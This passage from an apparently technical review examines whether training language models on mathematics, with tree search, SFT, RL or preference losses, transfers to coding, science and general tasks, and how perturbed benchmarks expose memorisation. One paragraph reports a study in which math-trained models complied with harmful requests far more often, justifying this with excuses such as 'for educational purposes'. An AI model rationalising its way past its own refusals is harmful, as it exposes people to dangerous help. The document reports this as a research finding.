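AlphaMath's average gain is 0.9 points larger than Self-Explore's, but only because of HumanEval. On the other four benchmarks, Self-Explore, which doesn't use tree search, gained an average of 3.1 points, compared with 2.3 for AlphaMath, which does. The HumanEval result may simply reflect practice in programming, because AlphaMath's solutions, like rStar-Math's, contain Python code.

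CPL's gain on HumanEval is more surprising, because it trains on written plans and ordinary mathematical working, with no Python. Excluding HumanEval, CPL's average gain is 4.1 points, 1.0 point more than Self-Explore's. Even this small lead cannot be credited to search alone, since CPL also writes plans and uses a different loss.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of plans separately in an early experiment without tree search. They had the model write one answer to each training question, either as a plan followed by a solution or as a solution alone, and fine-tuned it on the correct answers. The BBH score rose from 58.8% to 59.5% with plans and to 58.9% without them. The gain with plans was 0.7 points, compared with 1.8 for the complete CPL method. The difference between the two formats is only about 38 problems, and BBH was the only test outside mathematics in this experiment.

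In the first round of CPL's training, fine-tuning on correct solutions from the search raised the average score outside mathematics by 2.0 points, about a third of the final gain. The model barely improved at mathematics in that round, gaining 1.1 points on MATH and 0.6 on GSM8K, so stronger mathematical ability is unlikely to explain this early gain on other tasks.

The search's step values matter most in the preference stage. Wang and colleagues further trained the model from the end of round-one fine-tuning with three different losses, using data from the same searches. Whole-answer DPO compares complete responses, while step-level DPO compares individual steps without accounting for how much their values differ. All scores are percentages.

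| Further training | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval | GPQA | ARC-C | BBH | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 63.8 | 42.7 | 28.8 | 54.4 | 59.7 | 54.6 |
| Whole-answer DPO | 37.7 | 69.3 | 43.9 | 24.2 | 54.6 | 60.1 | 54.4 |
| Step-level DPO | 37.9 | 69.8 | 42.7 | 25.3 | 54.4 | 59.4 | 54.7 |
| Step-APO | 40.6 | 71.1 | 48.8 | 31.3 | 55.6 | 60.2 | 55.2 |

Step-level DPO on steps from a tree search raised the GSM8K score by 6.0 points and the MATH score by 1.6, but it did not help outside mathematics. GPQA fell from 28.8% to 25.3%, or seven fewer correct answers, and the other four scores hardly changed.

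Step-APO improved every score and raised the average outside mathematics by 2.2 points. The gain is 1.7 points if the HumanEval score is 46.3%, the figure in Wang and colleagues' main results for what appears to be the same model. They attribute the advantage to the loss's emphasis on critical steps. However, the preferred step always has the higher value, so the extra term strengthens the update on every pair. Ordinary DPO with a smaller $\beta$ or more training might have produced some of the benefit, and the comparison does not include such a control.

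CPL is good evidence that training on mathematics can improve performance elsewhere, but weak evidence that tree search is the reason. It lacks an experiment that trains one model on plan steps from tree search and another on plan steps from independent samples, with the same loss and compute. Huan and colleagues' RL model also improved outside mathematics without tree search, though it is larger and newer than CPL's model.

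### Science scores after training on science

MCTS-DPO's gain of 15.8 points on ARC-C does not show transfer from mathematics, because it followed training on science and commonsense questions, including ARC's own. The gain is easy to misread as transfer because the paper's abstract lists it directly after the gains on GSM8K and MATH. The introduction adds to the confusion by attributing the same gain to SciQ, another set of science questions and the only one of these tests whose questions Xie and colleagues kept out of training.

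The table compares several ways of training the same starting model on the science and commonsense questions. Direct training teaches the model to answer without reasoning. The version with a fixed search policy builds all its trees with the starting model instead of updating the model as it goes.

| Training on science and commonsense questions | ARC-C (%) | SciQ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 80.8 |
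| Direct training | 73.9 | 86.4 |
| MCTS-DPO with a fixed search policy | 70.8 | 87.4 |
| Preferences between whole answers | 75.3 | 87.6 |
| MCTS-DPO | 76.4 | 88.5 |

Direct training, which used no search or written reasoning, produced 13.3 of the 15.8 points gained on ARC-C. Most of the gain therefore came from practice on similar questions.

SciQ is a limited test of generalisation because it consists of multiple-choice science questions, as do the training tasks. MCTS-DPO raised accuracy on SciQ by 7.7 points, but training on preferences between whole answers raised it by 6.8, so searching over steps added only 0.9 points.

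Step-by-step reasoning did not always help on these tasks. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, direct training reached 79.3% and MCTS-DPO 74.8%. Xie and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning creates more opportunities for error when the model lacks the relevant facts. In one of their examples, from a science test, the question is which substance will increase in the atmosphere as people cut down a rainforest. The starting model correctly chose carbon. After training, the model reasoned that more carbon would lead to more plant growth, and so chose oxygen.

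Xie and colleagues' main results do not include scores for the model trained on GSM8K and MATH on any of these science and commonsense tests. Those scores, compared with the starting model's, would be the relevant evidence about transfer.

### Gains outside mathematics without gains inside it

Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024) came closer to a real test of transfer with ReST-MCTS\*. Their system uses tree search to find solutions, fine-tunes the policy on the correct ones, and trains a verifier on the results. They ran two rounds of this on three models. The questions came mainly from mathematics, though one source, TheoremQA, also covers subjects such as physics and finance.

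Each cell below shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training. The prompts contained no worked examples. C-Eval Hard is a set of difficult Chinese exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The Mistral model had already been fine-tuned on mathematics, and SciGLM on scientific questions.

| Starting model | MATH | GPQA | C-Eval Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 20.8 → 34.3 | 27.3 → 27.8 | 26.3 → 25.0 |
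| Mistral-7B (MetaMath) | 29.3 → 24.4 | 27.8 → 28.8 | 9.9 → 26.3 |
| SciGLM-6B | 25.2 → 23.9 | 23.7 → 31.8 | 52.0 → 52.0 |

LLaMA was the only model that improved at mathematics, and it hardly changed elsewhere. It gained 13.5 points on MATH, but answered only one more question correctly on GPQA and two fewer on C-Eval Hard. SciGLM and Mistral made the large gains outside mathematics, though their MATH scores fell. SciGLM answered 16 more GPQA questions correctly, and Mistral gained 16.4 points on C-Eval Hard. Neither gain is easy to attribute to better mathematical reasoning that carried over to other subjects.

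Mistral's gain on C-Eval probably reflects a change in the format of its answers. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Mistral started far below that, at 9.9%, and training raised its score only to about that level. LLaMA's results also show how much the prompt can matter. With a few worked examples and no further training, it scored 31.3% on GPQA, higher than its score without examples after two rounds of ReST-MCTS\*.

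Tree search does better in the comparison with other training methods. Zhang and colleagues also trained each model with ReST-EM, which samples solutions and keeps the correct ones, and with Self-Rewarding, in which the model judges its own solutions. After two rounds, ReST-MCTS\* scored highest of the three on both GPQA and C-Eval Hard for all three models. It beat the better alternative by two to six questions in each case.

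With LLaMA, ReST-MCTS\* led because it avoided the losses on GPQA and C-Eval Hard that both alternatives caused. All three methods raised its MATH score by about the same amount. Training on search traces may therefore harm a model's other abilities less than training on sampled solutions does, although the three methods also differ in how they choose the solutions. Zhang and colleagues say they still need to show that their method generalises beyond mathematics, to tasks such as coding.

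### Calculations in physics and chemistry

Chen, Liao and colleagues tested AlphaMath on OCWCourses, a set of 272 problems from university science courses. They describe it as a mathematical dataset in physics and chemistry, so a gain on it may mostly reflect better calculation, as may a gain on the physics questions in GPQA. AlphaMath can also use Python for the calculations.

Chen, Liao and colleagues also used this test for SVPO, a later method that trains on preferences between steps, in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024). They ran MCTS on questions from GSM8K and MATH, as they had for AlphaMath. The starting models had already gone through SFT on mathematical solutions. The table shows the scores of the policies alone, before and after training.

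| Method | Starting model | MATH (%) | OCWCourses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaMath | DeepSeekMath-Base | 33.2 → 53.6 | 9.2 → 26.1 |
| AlphaMath | Llama 3 8B | 18.7 → 36.8 | 2.9 → 6.6 |
| SVPO | DeepSeekMath after SFT | 56.9 → 59.5 | 27.5 → 34.2 |
| SVPO | Llama 3 8B after SFT | 46.5 → 48.8 | 10.3 → 11.1 |

With each method, DeepSeekMath and Llama made similar gains on MATH, but DeepSeekMath gained much more on OCWCourses. AlphaMath raised DeepSeekMath's OCWCourses score by 16.9 points and Llama's by 3.7, while SVPO raised them by 6.7 and 0.8. The transfer from mathematics training to science problems therefore seems to depend heavily on the starting model. DeepSeekMath had more mathematical pretraining, and Llama may have been too weak for gains to show on such a hard test.

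DeepSeekMath reached 25.0% on OCWCourses after ordinary fine-tuning on 27,000 worked solutions, only 1.1 points less than AlphaMath with the same base model. AlphaMath's large gain therefore does not show that tree search was necessary. The worked solutions came from people and GPT-4, whereas AlphaMath generated its own through tree search, so the search replaced expensive training data without producing a much better result.

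On OCWCourses, whole-solution DPO scored 28.3%, 0.8 points more than SFT, while SVPO scored 34.2%. SVPO beat whole-solution DPO by 5.9 points, or 16 problems, compared with 2.4 points on MATH. Preferences between steps therefore helped more on the science problems than on the kind of problem the model was trained on.

Part of that advantage comes from a value model, which SVPO trains alongside the policy and uses to limit how strongly the policy's preferences can shift. Without this link between the two, the score was 32.1%, still 3.8 points above whole-solution DPO. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, ordinary step-level DPO did not help outside mathematics. The tests may explain the difference, since scores on OCWCourses depend much more directly on accurate calculation than scores on ARC-C or BBH do.

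### Gains from searching at test time

Some of the highest scores outside mathematics come from policies that had no additional training. *LLaMA-Berry* (2024) describes a search system that repeatedly revises complete solutions and uses a second model to compare them in pairs. It reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 30.4% to 92.4% on GPQA and from 60.5% to 88.3% on MMLU-STEM with 16 rollouts per question. The policy's parameters did not change, so these gains cannot show that it learned anything transferable from mathematics.

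The scores could show that a verifier trained on mathematics works in science if the comparison model chose the answers, but the GPQA score is hard to believe in that case. It is 14 points higher than the score the paper lists for OpenAI's o1, a much stronger model, while a majority vote over eight answers from Llama reached only 39.4%. The main text describes the metric as the "solved rate of problems". If a question counts as solved when any of the 16 attempts is right, a high score means little on a four-option test, because 16 independent random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time.

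Zhang and colleagues' results on SciBench, a collection of university-level problems in chemistry, physics and mathematics, also come from search at test time. ReST-MCTS\* raised the average score of Zhipu AI's GLM4 from 12.7% to 16.8%, and that of GPT-3.5 from 6.9% to 10.1%. Neither model had been self-trained on mathematics. The verifier's initial training data also included more than 11,000 science questions, so the verifier was not being applied to a new field. Zhang and colleagues did not study how self-training on mathematics affects SciBench scores, but suggest it as a question for later research on transfer.

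## Why mathematics training helps or harms other abilities

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why one kind of mathematics training improves performance in coding or science while another harms it. Training may do less damage if the traces resemble what the model would have written itself. Ways of working, such as checking a result or giving up on a bad approach, may transfer more than mathematical content does. Varied training data may also teach more general habits than uniform data does. All three explanations could be true at once. Among the studies in this section, only Xie and colleagues' work on MCTS-DPO used tree search. The others compare forms of mathematics training without it, so their evidence is indirect.

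### Training on the model's own outputs

Huan and colleagues published transfer results for 15 of the fine-tuned models in their audit. As measured by the Transferability Index, all nine SFT models did worse than their starting models on non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six RL models did better. Eight of the nine SFT models improved on other reasoning tasks, so SFT mostly harmed performance on non-reasoning tasks.

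The audit does not compare SFT and RL fairly, because seven of the nine SFT models started from versions that already followed instructions well and so had more to lose, while all six RL models started from base models. The experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base removes this problem because all three trained versions started from that model and used the same 47,000 mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, generated the solutions for SFT.

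| Non-reasoning test | Base (%) | Think SFT (%) | No-think SFT (%) | RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

Some of this harm probably comes from changes in the form of the answers. Guessing on HaluEval's yes-or-no questions would score about 50%, so a model that scores 2% must usually be failing to give a readable answer. In another example, the prompt asked for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets, and the SFT model's response contained "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", words typical of long mathematical deliberation.

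Huan and colleagues also used KL divergence to measure how far training had changed the models' token probabilities. The divergence is zero when two models' probabilities are identical. On IFEval prompts, the no-think model's divergence from the base model was 0.283 and the RL model's was 0.019. On MATH-500 problems, the figures were 0.372 and 0.084. RL therefore changed the model less on the non-mathematical prompts than on the mathematical ones.

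Changes inside the network predicted harm less reliably. On non-reasoning tasks, the average internal representation shifted almost as much in the RL model (36.9 on the paper's scale) as in the think model (38.2), but the RL model's average score rose from 45.7% to 53.2% while the think model's fell to 21.1%. The no-think model's representation shifted three times as much, but its score fell less than the think model's.

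The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the traces, because RL trains on failures as well as successes, and its learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was one-fiftieth of the rate for SFT. In the 2026 conference version, Huan and colleagues credit on-policy training for the transfer and add that it doesn't matter whether the training signal comes from RL or supervised learning. Their claim is relevant to tree search because many tree-search recipes apply SFT to solutions that the model found itself.

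### Why the author of a trace could matter

SFT raises the score of each token it trains on by an amount proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. The increase is therefore 19 times as large for a token with a probability of 5% as for one with a probability of 95%. Another model's traces contain more of these unlikely tokens than the model's own traces do, including phrasing unrelated to solving the problem.

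*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) describes the same effect by rewriting SFT as a kind of reinforcement learning. For a demonstrated output $y^*$,

$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The right-hand side has the form of a reinforcement learning update with the fraction as the reward. That reward is zero for every output except the demonstrated one, and it grows as the demonstrated output becomes less likely under the model. *On the Generalization of SFT* offsets this effect by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability. This change outperformed standard SFT on mathematics, coding and tasks that combine text with images.

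If a model instead trains on its own unfiltered outputs, the expected SFT update at the start is zero, so any expected change comes from the filtering. Suppose a share $r$ of its attempts at a problem succeed and training keeps only those. The KL divergence of the kept attempts from the model's ordinary output is then $-\ln r$, which is 0.7 if half succeed and 4.6 if 1% do. Even 4.6 is a small change per token when spread over a solution of several hundred tokens.

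Tree search filters more heavily, but its effect is still limited. If the policy proposes eight candidates at each of ten steps, the search can make any trace at most $8^{10}$ times as likely as plain sampling would, which limits the divergence to $10 \ln 8$, or about 21. Text by another model has no such limit. A smaller change on mathematics problems makes harm elsewhere less likely, though it doesn't guarantee less harm.

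MCTS-DPO is close to this ideal, because the updated model runs each new search. rStar-Math is further from it, because each round retrains the original base model on traces from a fine-tuned successor, so the limit applies to the successor and not to the model in training. Later rounds may also have kept some of the style of the 236B model that wrote the first traces. rStar-Math's benchmarks are all in mathematics, so they would not reveal any resulting loss of other abilities.

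### The theorem behind MCTS-DPO

Xie and colleagues give a separate argument for on-policy data. They consider one prompt with a best answer $y^*$ and $n$ worse ones. In each of $M$ rounds, they draw a pair of answers, label the better one and train the model until the preference loss is zero for every pair drawn so far.

In the offline version, the pairs come from a fixed distribution. Suppose this distribution gives some wrong answer a probability of at most $\epsilon$, while the model in training gives it at least $c$ at some point. Then, after $M$ rounds, there is a probability of at least $1 - 2\epsilon M$ that some model fits every pair perfectly but gives the best answer a probability of at most $1-c$. This happens because the wrong answer probably never appears in a pair, so training never rejects it. With $\epsilon = 0.1\%$, $M = 100$ and $c = 60\%$, there is at least an 80% chance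 that a model could fit all the data and still give the best answer a probability of at most 40%.

The online version draws each pair from the latest model, so any wrong answer that the model still favours tends to appear in a pair, and training removes it. Xie and colleagues prove that every model with zero loss gives the best answer a probability of 1 once $M$ exceeds $n+1$.

A real problem has far too many possible wrong solutions for any practical training run to meet this condition. The offline result also shows only that a bad model can fit the data, not that training will produce one. Both results are about finding the best answer to a training prompt, so we can't infer from them whether the model keeps its other abilities.

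Updating the search policy made little difference in mathematics. When the search did not use the benchmark's own solutions, MCTS-DPO scored 80.7% on GSM8K and 32.2% on MATH with an updated policy, compared with 79.9% and 31.9% when the starting model built all the trees. The updated version's lead was larger after training on science and commonsense questions, at 6.3 points on CommonsenseQA. However, it had used 47.8% of the training data by then, and the fixed version only 19.2%.

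On-policy training can also cause forgetting. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, ARC-C scores repeatedly rose and then dipped during training, which they attribute to the model periodically losing knowledge as it is updated. In Huan and colleagues' audit, DAPO-Qwen-32B also got worse on non-reasoning tasks, though it was the only RL model that did. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2026) proposes replaying general training data during RL to preserve the general abilities of models that handle images and text.

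### Losses that longer training reversed

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence against blaming other models' traces for harm to other abilities, in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the same two models Huan and colleagues used. After one pass through the data, the model showed the familiar pattern: it was much better at mathematics but worse at following instructions. They then kept training for eight passes.

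Many scores outside mathematics fell early in training and then recovered. By the end, IFEval had risen from 64.2% to 68.9%, GPQA-Diamond from 44.1% to 63.3%, and HaluEval from 54.7% to 72.8%. Huan and colleagues trained their SFT models for about 140 updates, while Ren and colleagues trained theirs for 640, so Huan and colleagues may have stopped when scores were near their lowest. Responses also became much longer early in training and then shorter, which suggests that the model imitated the length of the traces before it learned to reason efficiently.

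Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with RL, using the same problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, and the results on general abilities were mixed. This shows that training on another model's traces need not cause lasting harm. It doesn't show that SFT is better in general, because RL is sensitive to its settings and the two methods used different amounts of compute.

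The recovery depended on the model. Qwen3-1.7B gained little or got worse on every benchmark, even late in training. InternLM2.5-20B, from another family, improved at coding and science but ended with a lower IFEval score, 46.9% compared with 51.1%. Traces close to the model's own outputs may therefore help most when the model is weak or the training is short, and several of the tree-search studies used weak models and short training.

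### Methods that carry over

To separate reasoning methods from mathematical knowledge, Ren and colleagues trained models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 7 and 8 and a target of 29, a player might try 3 × 8 + 7, get 31, go back and find 3 × 7 + 8. The game requires trial and error but almost no mathematical knowledge. Qwen3-32B again generated the traces, which included the failed attempts.

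The table shows Qwen3-14B-Base's scores after training on about 20,000 examples of each kind. The "final solutions only" set has the same mathematics problems and final solutions as the "with exploration" set, but leaves out the deliberation that precedes them. MMLU-Pro is a broad exam that relies heavily on knowledge.

| Training data | AIME 2024 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | IFEval (%) |
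|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Countdown, with exploration | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 65.4 | 61.3 |
| Mathematics, final solutions only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, with exploration | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, human-written solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |

Practice on Countdown, a number game, improved coding and science more than practice on real mathematics problems without exploration. This is hard to explain by mathematical content. Content still matters, though, because practice on mathematics problems with exploration beat Countdown on every test in the table.

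The model may already have been able to explore, and training on Countdown may only have made it do so more often. InternLM2.5-20B, which was initially weaker, gained almost nothing in mathematics from the same traces. Its GPQA score rose only from 20.9% to 25.3%, which is about the level of random guessing, and its IFEval score fell by 11.5 points.

The human-written solutions did the most damage. Ren and colleagues blame the quality of these solutions, since many are short and some skip steps. The on-policy explanation fits just as well, because a larger Qwen model's solutions are probably closer than human ones to what a Qwen base model would write.

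Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, also changed the reasoning while keeping the questions fixed. The model s1.1 is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on long answers to 1,000 questions, mostly mathematical. It gained an average of 4.8 points on six tests outside mathematics. When the researchers instead trained the original model on versions of the answers shortened by GPT-4o, it lost an average of 6.6 points, although it still improved on GPQA.

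LIMO, another version of the same model, was trained on only 817 long mathematics solutions and improved on all six tests, by an average of 7.2 points. Its answers also became much longer, with the average on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, rising from 414 tokens to 2,303. Part of the gain may therefore come from using more computation on each question. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether prompting for longer reasoning would have a similar effect.

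The same habit can be harmful elsewhere. In Huan and colleagues' audit, LIMO and s1.1 improved on other reasoning tasks but got worse on non-reasoning ones. Ren and colleagues found a more serious problem. After training on mathematics with exploration, models complied with harmful requests much more often, frequently after producing an excuse such as "for educational purposes". Such excuses appeared in 67.3% of responses, compared with 31.0% after training on final solutions only and 6.3% for the base model. Ren and colleagues suggest that a habit of working around obstacles can extend to the model's own refusals.

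### Shared methods and shared topics

A model could also learn a solution method and apply it to a new topic. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,000 problems in probability and combinatorics. Half were best solved by finding a quantity that stays constant, and half by counting the same collection in two ways.

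They fine-tuned a separate model on each of the four combinations of topic and method. To test transfer to probability problems about constant quantities, for example, they compared a model trained on combinatorics problems that used the same method to one trained on probability problems that used the other method. Each combination served as the test once, so a training set that was better overall could not produce the average difference between same-method and same-topic training.

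A shared method gave better results than a shared topic in all 20 comparisons across five base models, by an average of 10.8 points. It did so again in all 20 comparisons in a second experiment with number theory and geometry, by an average of 14.3 points. If similar wording determined the results, we would expect the opposite, because problems on the same topic were worded more alike.

Four of the five models started with scores near zero, so their total gains are hard to interpret because they may have learned how to present an answer. The comparison between methods and topics is more reliable, since both training sets could teach that. The fifth model, Qwen3-4B-Base, started at 28% to 45% in the first experiment. It gained an average of 9.9 points from training on a shared method and lost 6.3 from training on a shared topic.

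Every test was in mathematics, so the study doesn't show that a method would carry over to law or medicine. A shared method can also be narrow. In the second experiment, half the problems used the pigeonhole principle (if there are more objects than boxes, some box must hold at least two), and a model could do well on these by reusing nearly the same formula in a new setting.

### What the winning path leaves out

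These results suggest a possible weakness in traces from tree search. Because the search program backtracks, the policy often doesn't have to. In the Countdown example, a tree search could explore 3 × 8, find that it leads to 31, return to the start and then find 3 × 7 + 8. SFT on the winning path would show the model only the successful calculation, so the model might learn to choose a better first step without learning to notice and correct a bad one.

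Training on preferences keeps some information about the dead end. Training on a pair of steps makes the model less likely to write 3 × 8 and more likely to write 3 × 7, but it doesn't show the model how to recover after writing 3 × 8. A winning path can show this if the policy made and corrected the mistake within that path.

Ren and colleagues came closest to testing this concern when they compared mathematics traces with and without exploration. Removing the exploration lowered scores on both LiveCodeBench and GPQA-Diamond by about 15 points, but it raised the IFEval score by 2.8 points and greatly reduced the damage to refusals. If winning paths behave like these shorter solutions, they should produce modest gains in other reasoning tasks with fewer side effects. CPL's gains outside mathematics, which came from orderly plans, also suggest that a model can transfer some of what it learns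 without seeing failed attempts.

More exploration in training traces isn't always better. Ren and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which models trained on correct traces with many branches searched inefficiently, while those trained on more direct traces transferred better. A direct test of whether exploration helps would train one model on the winning paths from a set of search trees and another on a written account of the same searches, including some dead ends. The tree-search recipes described earlier don't include this comparison.

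### Variety in the training data

Zhou and colleagues compared five kinds of mathematics training. The table covers the three that don't involve long reasoning or RL. It compares each model's results on eight tests of general reasoning with those of a similar model trained without the mathematics training. All the models were also trained on ordinary conversations.

| Mathematics training | Model | Tests improved | Average change (points) |
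|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on mathematical text | DeepSeekMath | 6 | +2.1 |
| Further pretraining on mathematical text | Rho-Math | 4 | −1.3 |
| SFT on science and mathematics questions | MAmmoTH2 | 4 | −0.1 |
| SFT on short written solutions | Math-CoT | 2 | −1.2 |
| SFT on short solutions with code | Math-PoT | 2 | −0.6 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that broad material transfers better than narrow sets of problems. They plotted the questions and texts by similarity of meaning and found that OpenWebMath, a large collection of mathematical web pages, overlapped more with the general tests than MetaMath did, the source of the short written solutions. But the average for Rho-Math, the model trained on OpenWebMath, fell slightly more than Math-CoT's. Only DeepSeekMath's results clearly support the conclusion, and it started from a coding model, which may have had more to gain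 from ordinary text.

The fourth kind of training was SFT on long solutions, as in LIMO and s1.1, and the fifth was RL. RL's benefits varied with the starting model. Qwen2.5-7B gained 11.6 points on GPQA but changed by no more than a point on LogiQA, ARC-C and HumanEval. Qwen2.5-32B gained between 9 and 13 points on those three but nothing on GPQA. The five kinds of training started from different models and were evaluated partly on different tests, so the study's results can't be used to rank them.

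Repeated training on a small set of problems can help more than a single pass through a larger set. With the same number of updates, Ren and colleagues got better results from eight passes through 2,500 problems than from one pass through 20,000. The scores were 59.9% versus 46.8% on GPQA-Diamond and 63.4% versus 59.8% on IFEval. Eight passes through the larger set did better still, but that run processed eight times as many examples.

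Different solutions to the same problem are another source of variety. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) described each correct solution by the types of reasoning steps it uses and their order. They selected two equally large sets from one pool, one of widely differing solutions and one of similar solutions. They fine-tuned a copy of OLMo3-7B, an open model, on each set and then gave both copies the same RL training.

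The tests were mostly computer-generated puzzles. On types of puzzle absent from SFT, the model trained on varied solutions solved a share of problems within eight attempts that was 16.9 percentage points higher. It also did better on puzzles harder than any in either training stage. Overall, it solved 1,133 problems that the other model missed, and missed 53 that the other model solved. In another experiment, one model wrote all the candidate solutions. Selecting varied ones still raised the average share of problems solved within eight attempts on ten mathematics benchmarks by 3.4 to 6.2 percentage points, so the benefit doesn't depend on combining solutions from several models.

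Variety may help by preparing the model for RL. The form of RL in this study compares several attempts at each problem, so it learns nothing from a problem if all the attempts succeed or all fail. For $G$ attempts with a success rate of $p$, the chance of a useful mixture is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If a model solves each of two problems half the time, eight attempts at either one have a 99% chance of including both correct and incorrect answers. A model that always solves one problem and never solves the other has the same average accuracy but gives RL nothing to learn from. In a check before RL, the model trained on varied solutions had mixed results on 35 of 64 problems, compared with 30 for the other model. This difference is in the expected direction but amounts to only five problems.

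The comparison probably exaggerates the usual benefit of variety, because the researchers deliberately made the other set repetitive. In separate tests on three public collections, their method also beat random selection, a more realistic alternative. The main results were all measured after RL, so they don't show that varied solutions would improve a model trained by SFT alone. They also don't cover transfer from mathematics to other fields. The study did test transfer from puzzles to mathematics, where solutions by several models led to better results than solutions by one.

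A search tree can provide this variety because it often contains several correct routes to the same answer, but the rule for choosing traces may remove it. In the worked tree, for example, rStar-Math's rule drops the only correct trace through step B. Keeping the best correct trace from each branch would preserve both routes, but it would also include some steps with lower Q-values.

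## Results on altered and newly written problems

A model that has learned only one way to solve a problem may keep using it after the problem has changed. Public benchmarks rarely reveal this, because their problems closely resemble the ones that models train on. To detect it, researchers can alter known problems so that a memorised answer or method no longer works, which gives a perturbed benchmark, or they can use problems that people wrote after the model finished training.

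### One problem altered seven ways

Maya has 99 tickets numbered 1 to 99 and stamps every ticket whose number is a multiple of 3 or 5. How many does she stamp? This is the counting problem from the worked tree retold as a story, so the answer is still 46.

| Alteration | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| New names | Maya becomes Omar, and the tickets become coupons | 46 |
| New numbers | Multiples of 4 or of 7 | 35 |
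| Irrelevant fact | "Twelve of the tickets are blue." | 46 |
| Extra condition | Multiples of 3, of 5 or of 7 | 54 |
| Disguised text | The words appear in reverse order, with instructions for restoring them | 46 |
| Old method fails | Multiples of 6 or of 10 | 22 |
| Contradiction | "She leaves exactly 60 tickets unstamped." | The conditions conflict |

Changing the numbers to 6 and 10 can cause an error that changing them to 4 and 7 would not, though both changes look minor. A model may have learned to find the overlap by multiplying the two numbers, which works only when they share no factor. Tickets 30, 60 and 90 are multiples of both 6 and 10, but a model using this method subtracts only the multiples of 60 and gets 24.

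A lower score on altered problems can have causes other than memorisation. Adding the multiples of 7 creates more overlaps to subtract, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, going from five steps to ten lowers its success rate from 90% to 82%, even if it has memorised nothing. A steady score doesn't rule out memorisation either, because three of the alterations leave the answer at 46, and a model that repeated the memorised answer would pass them.

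A more informative test makes the same kind of alteration to problems the model has trained on and to similar problems it has not. Scores should fall on both sets if the alteration adds difficulty, but mainly on the training problems if the model relied on memorisation.

### Changed numbers in school problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, an influential early test, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-problem test. They kept the new numbers close to the original ranges so that harder arithmetic would not explain a lower score.

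Scores still varied between versions, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was on the high side of the range, which Mirzadeh and colleagues regard as a possible sign of contamination. But every model was tested on the same 100 originals, which might be a little easier than the typical variant, so the 21 results are not independent evidence. GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B scored almost as well on the variants, however, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain all of the larger drops.

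The largest drops, of up to 65%, came from adding a statement that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time matched patterns and did not reason logically. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. School word problems rarely include irrelevant information, so a model can learn to use every number it sees and still carry out each calculation correctly.

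### Edits that defeat the old method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) changed more than the details of problems. Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH and edited each in two ways. The simple edit leaves the original method usable. The hard edit changes as few words as possible but makes that method fail, so the problem needs a more difficult one. Both edits change the answer. The models were not allowed to run code, because a brute-force program would solve many of the problems.

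Of the 279 originals, 164 come from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set, so we can compare problems that many models have trained on with problems they should not have seen. Each cell below shows the percentage solved before and after the edit.

| Model | Simple edit, training problems | Simple edit, test problems | Hard edit, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3 → 7.3 | 5.2 → 7.8 | 21.2 → 5.7 |
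| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.1 → 35.4 | 24.3 → 26.1 | 36.6 → 10.0 |
| NuminaMath-7B-CoT | 51.2 → 44.5 | 33.0 → 33.9 | 43.7 → 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 59.1 → 50.0 | 58.3 → 53.9 | 58.8 → 27.2 |
| o1-mini | 93.9 → 93.3 | 94.8 → 97.4 | 94.3 → 78.5 |

MetaMath-13B shows the pattern that memorisation should produce. It solved 53 of the 164 training problems but only 12 after the simple edit, while its score on the test problems rose slightly. Llama and NuminaMath show the same pattern more weakly, and OpenAI's o1-mini, the strongest model in the table, barely shows it.

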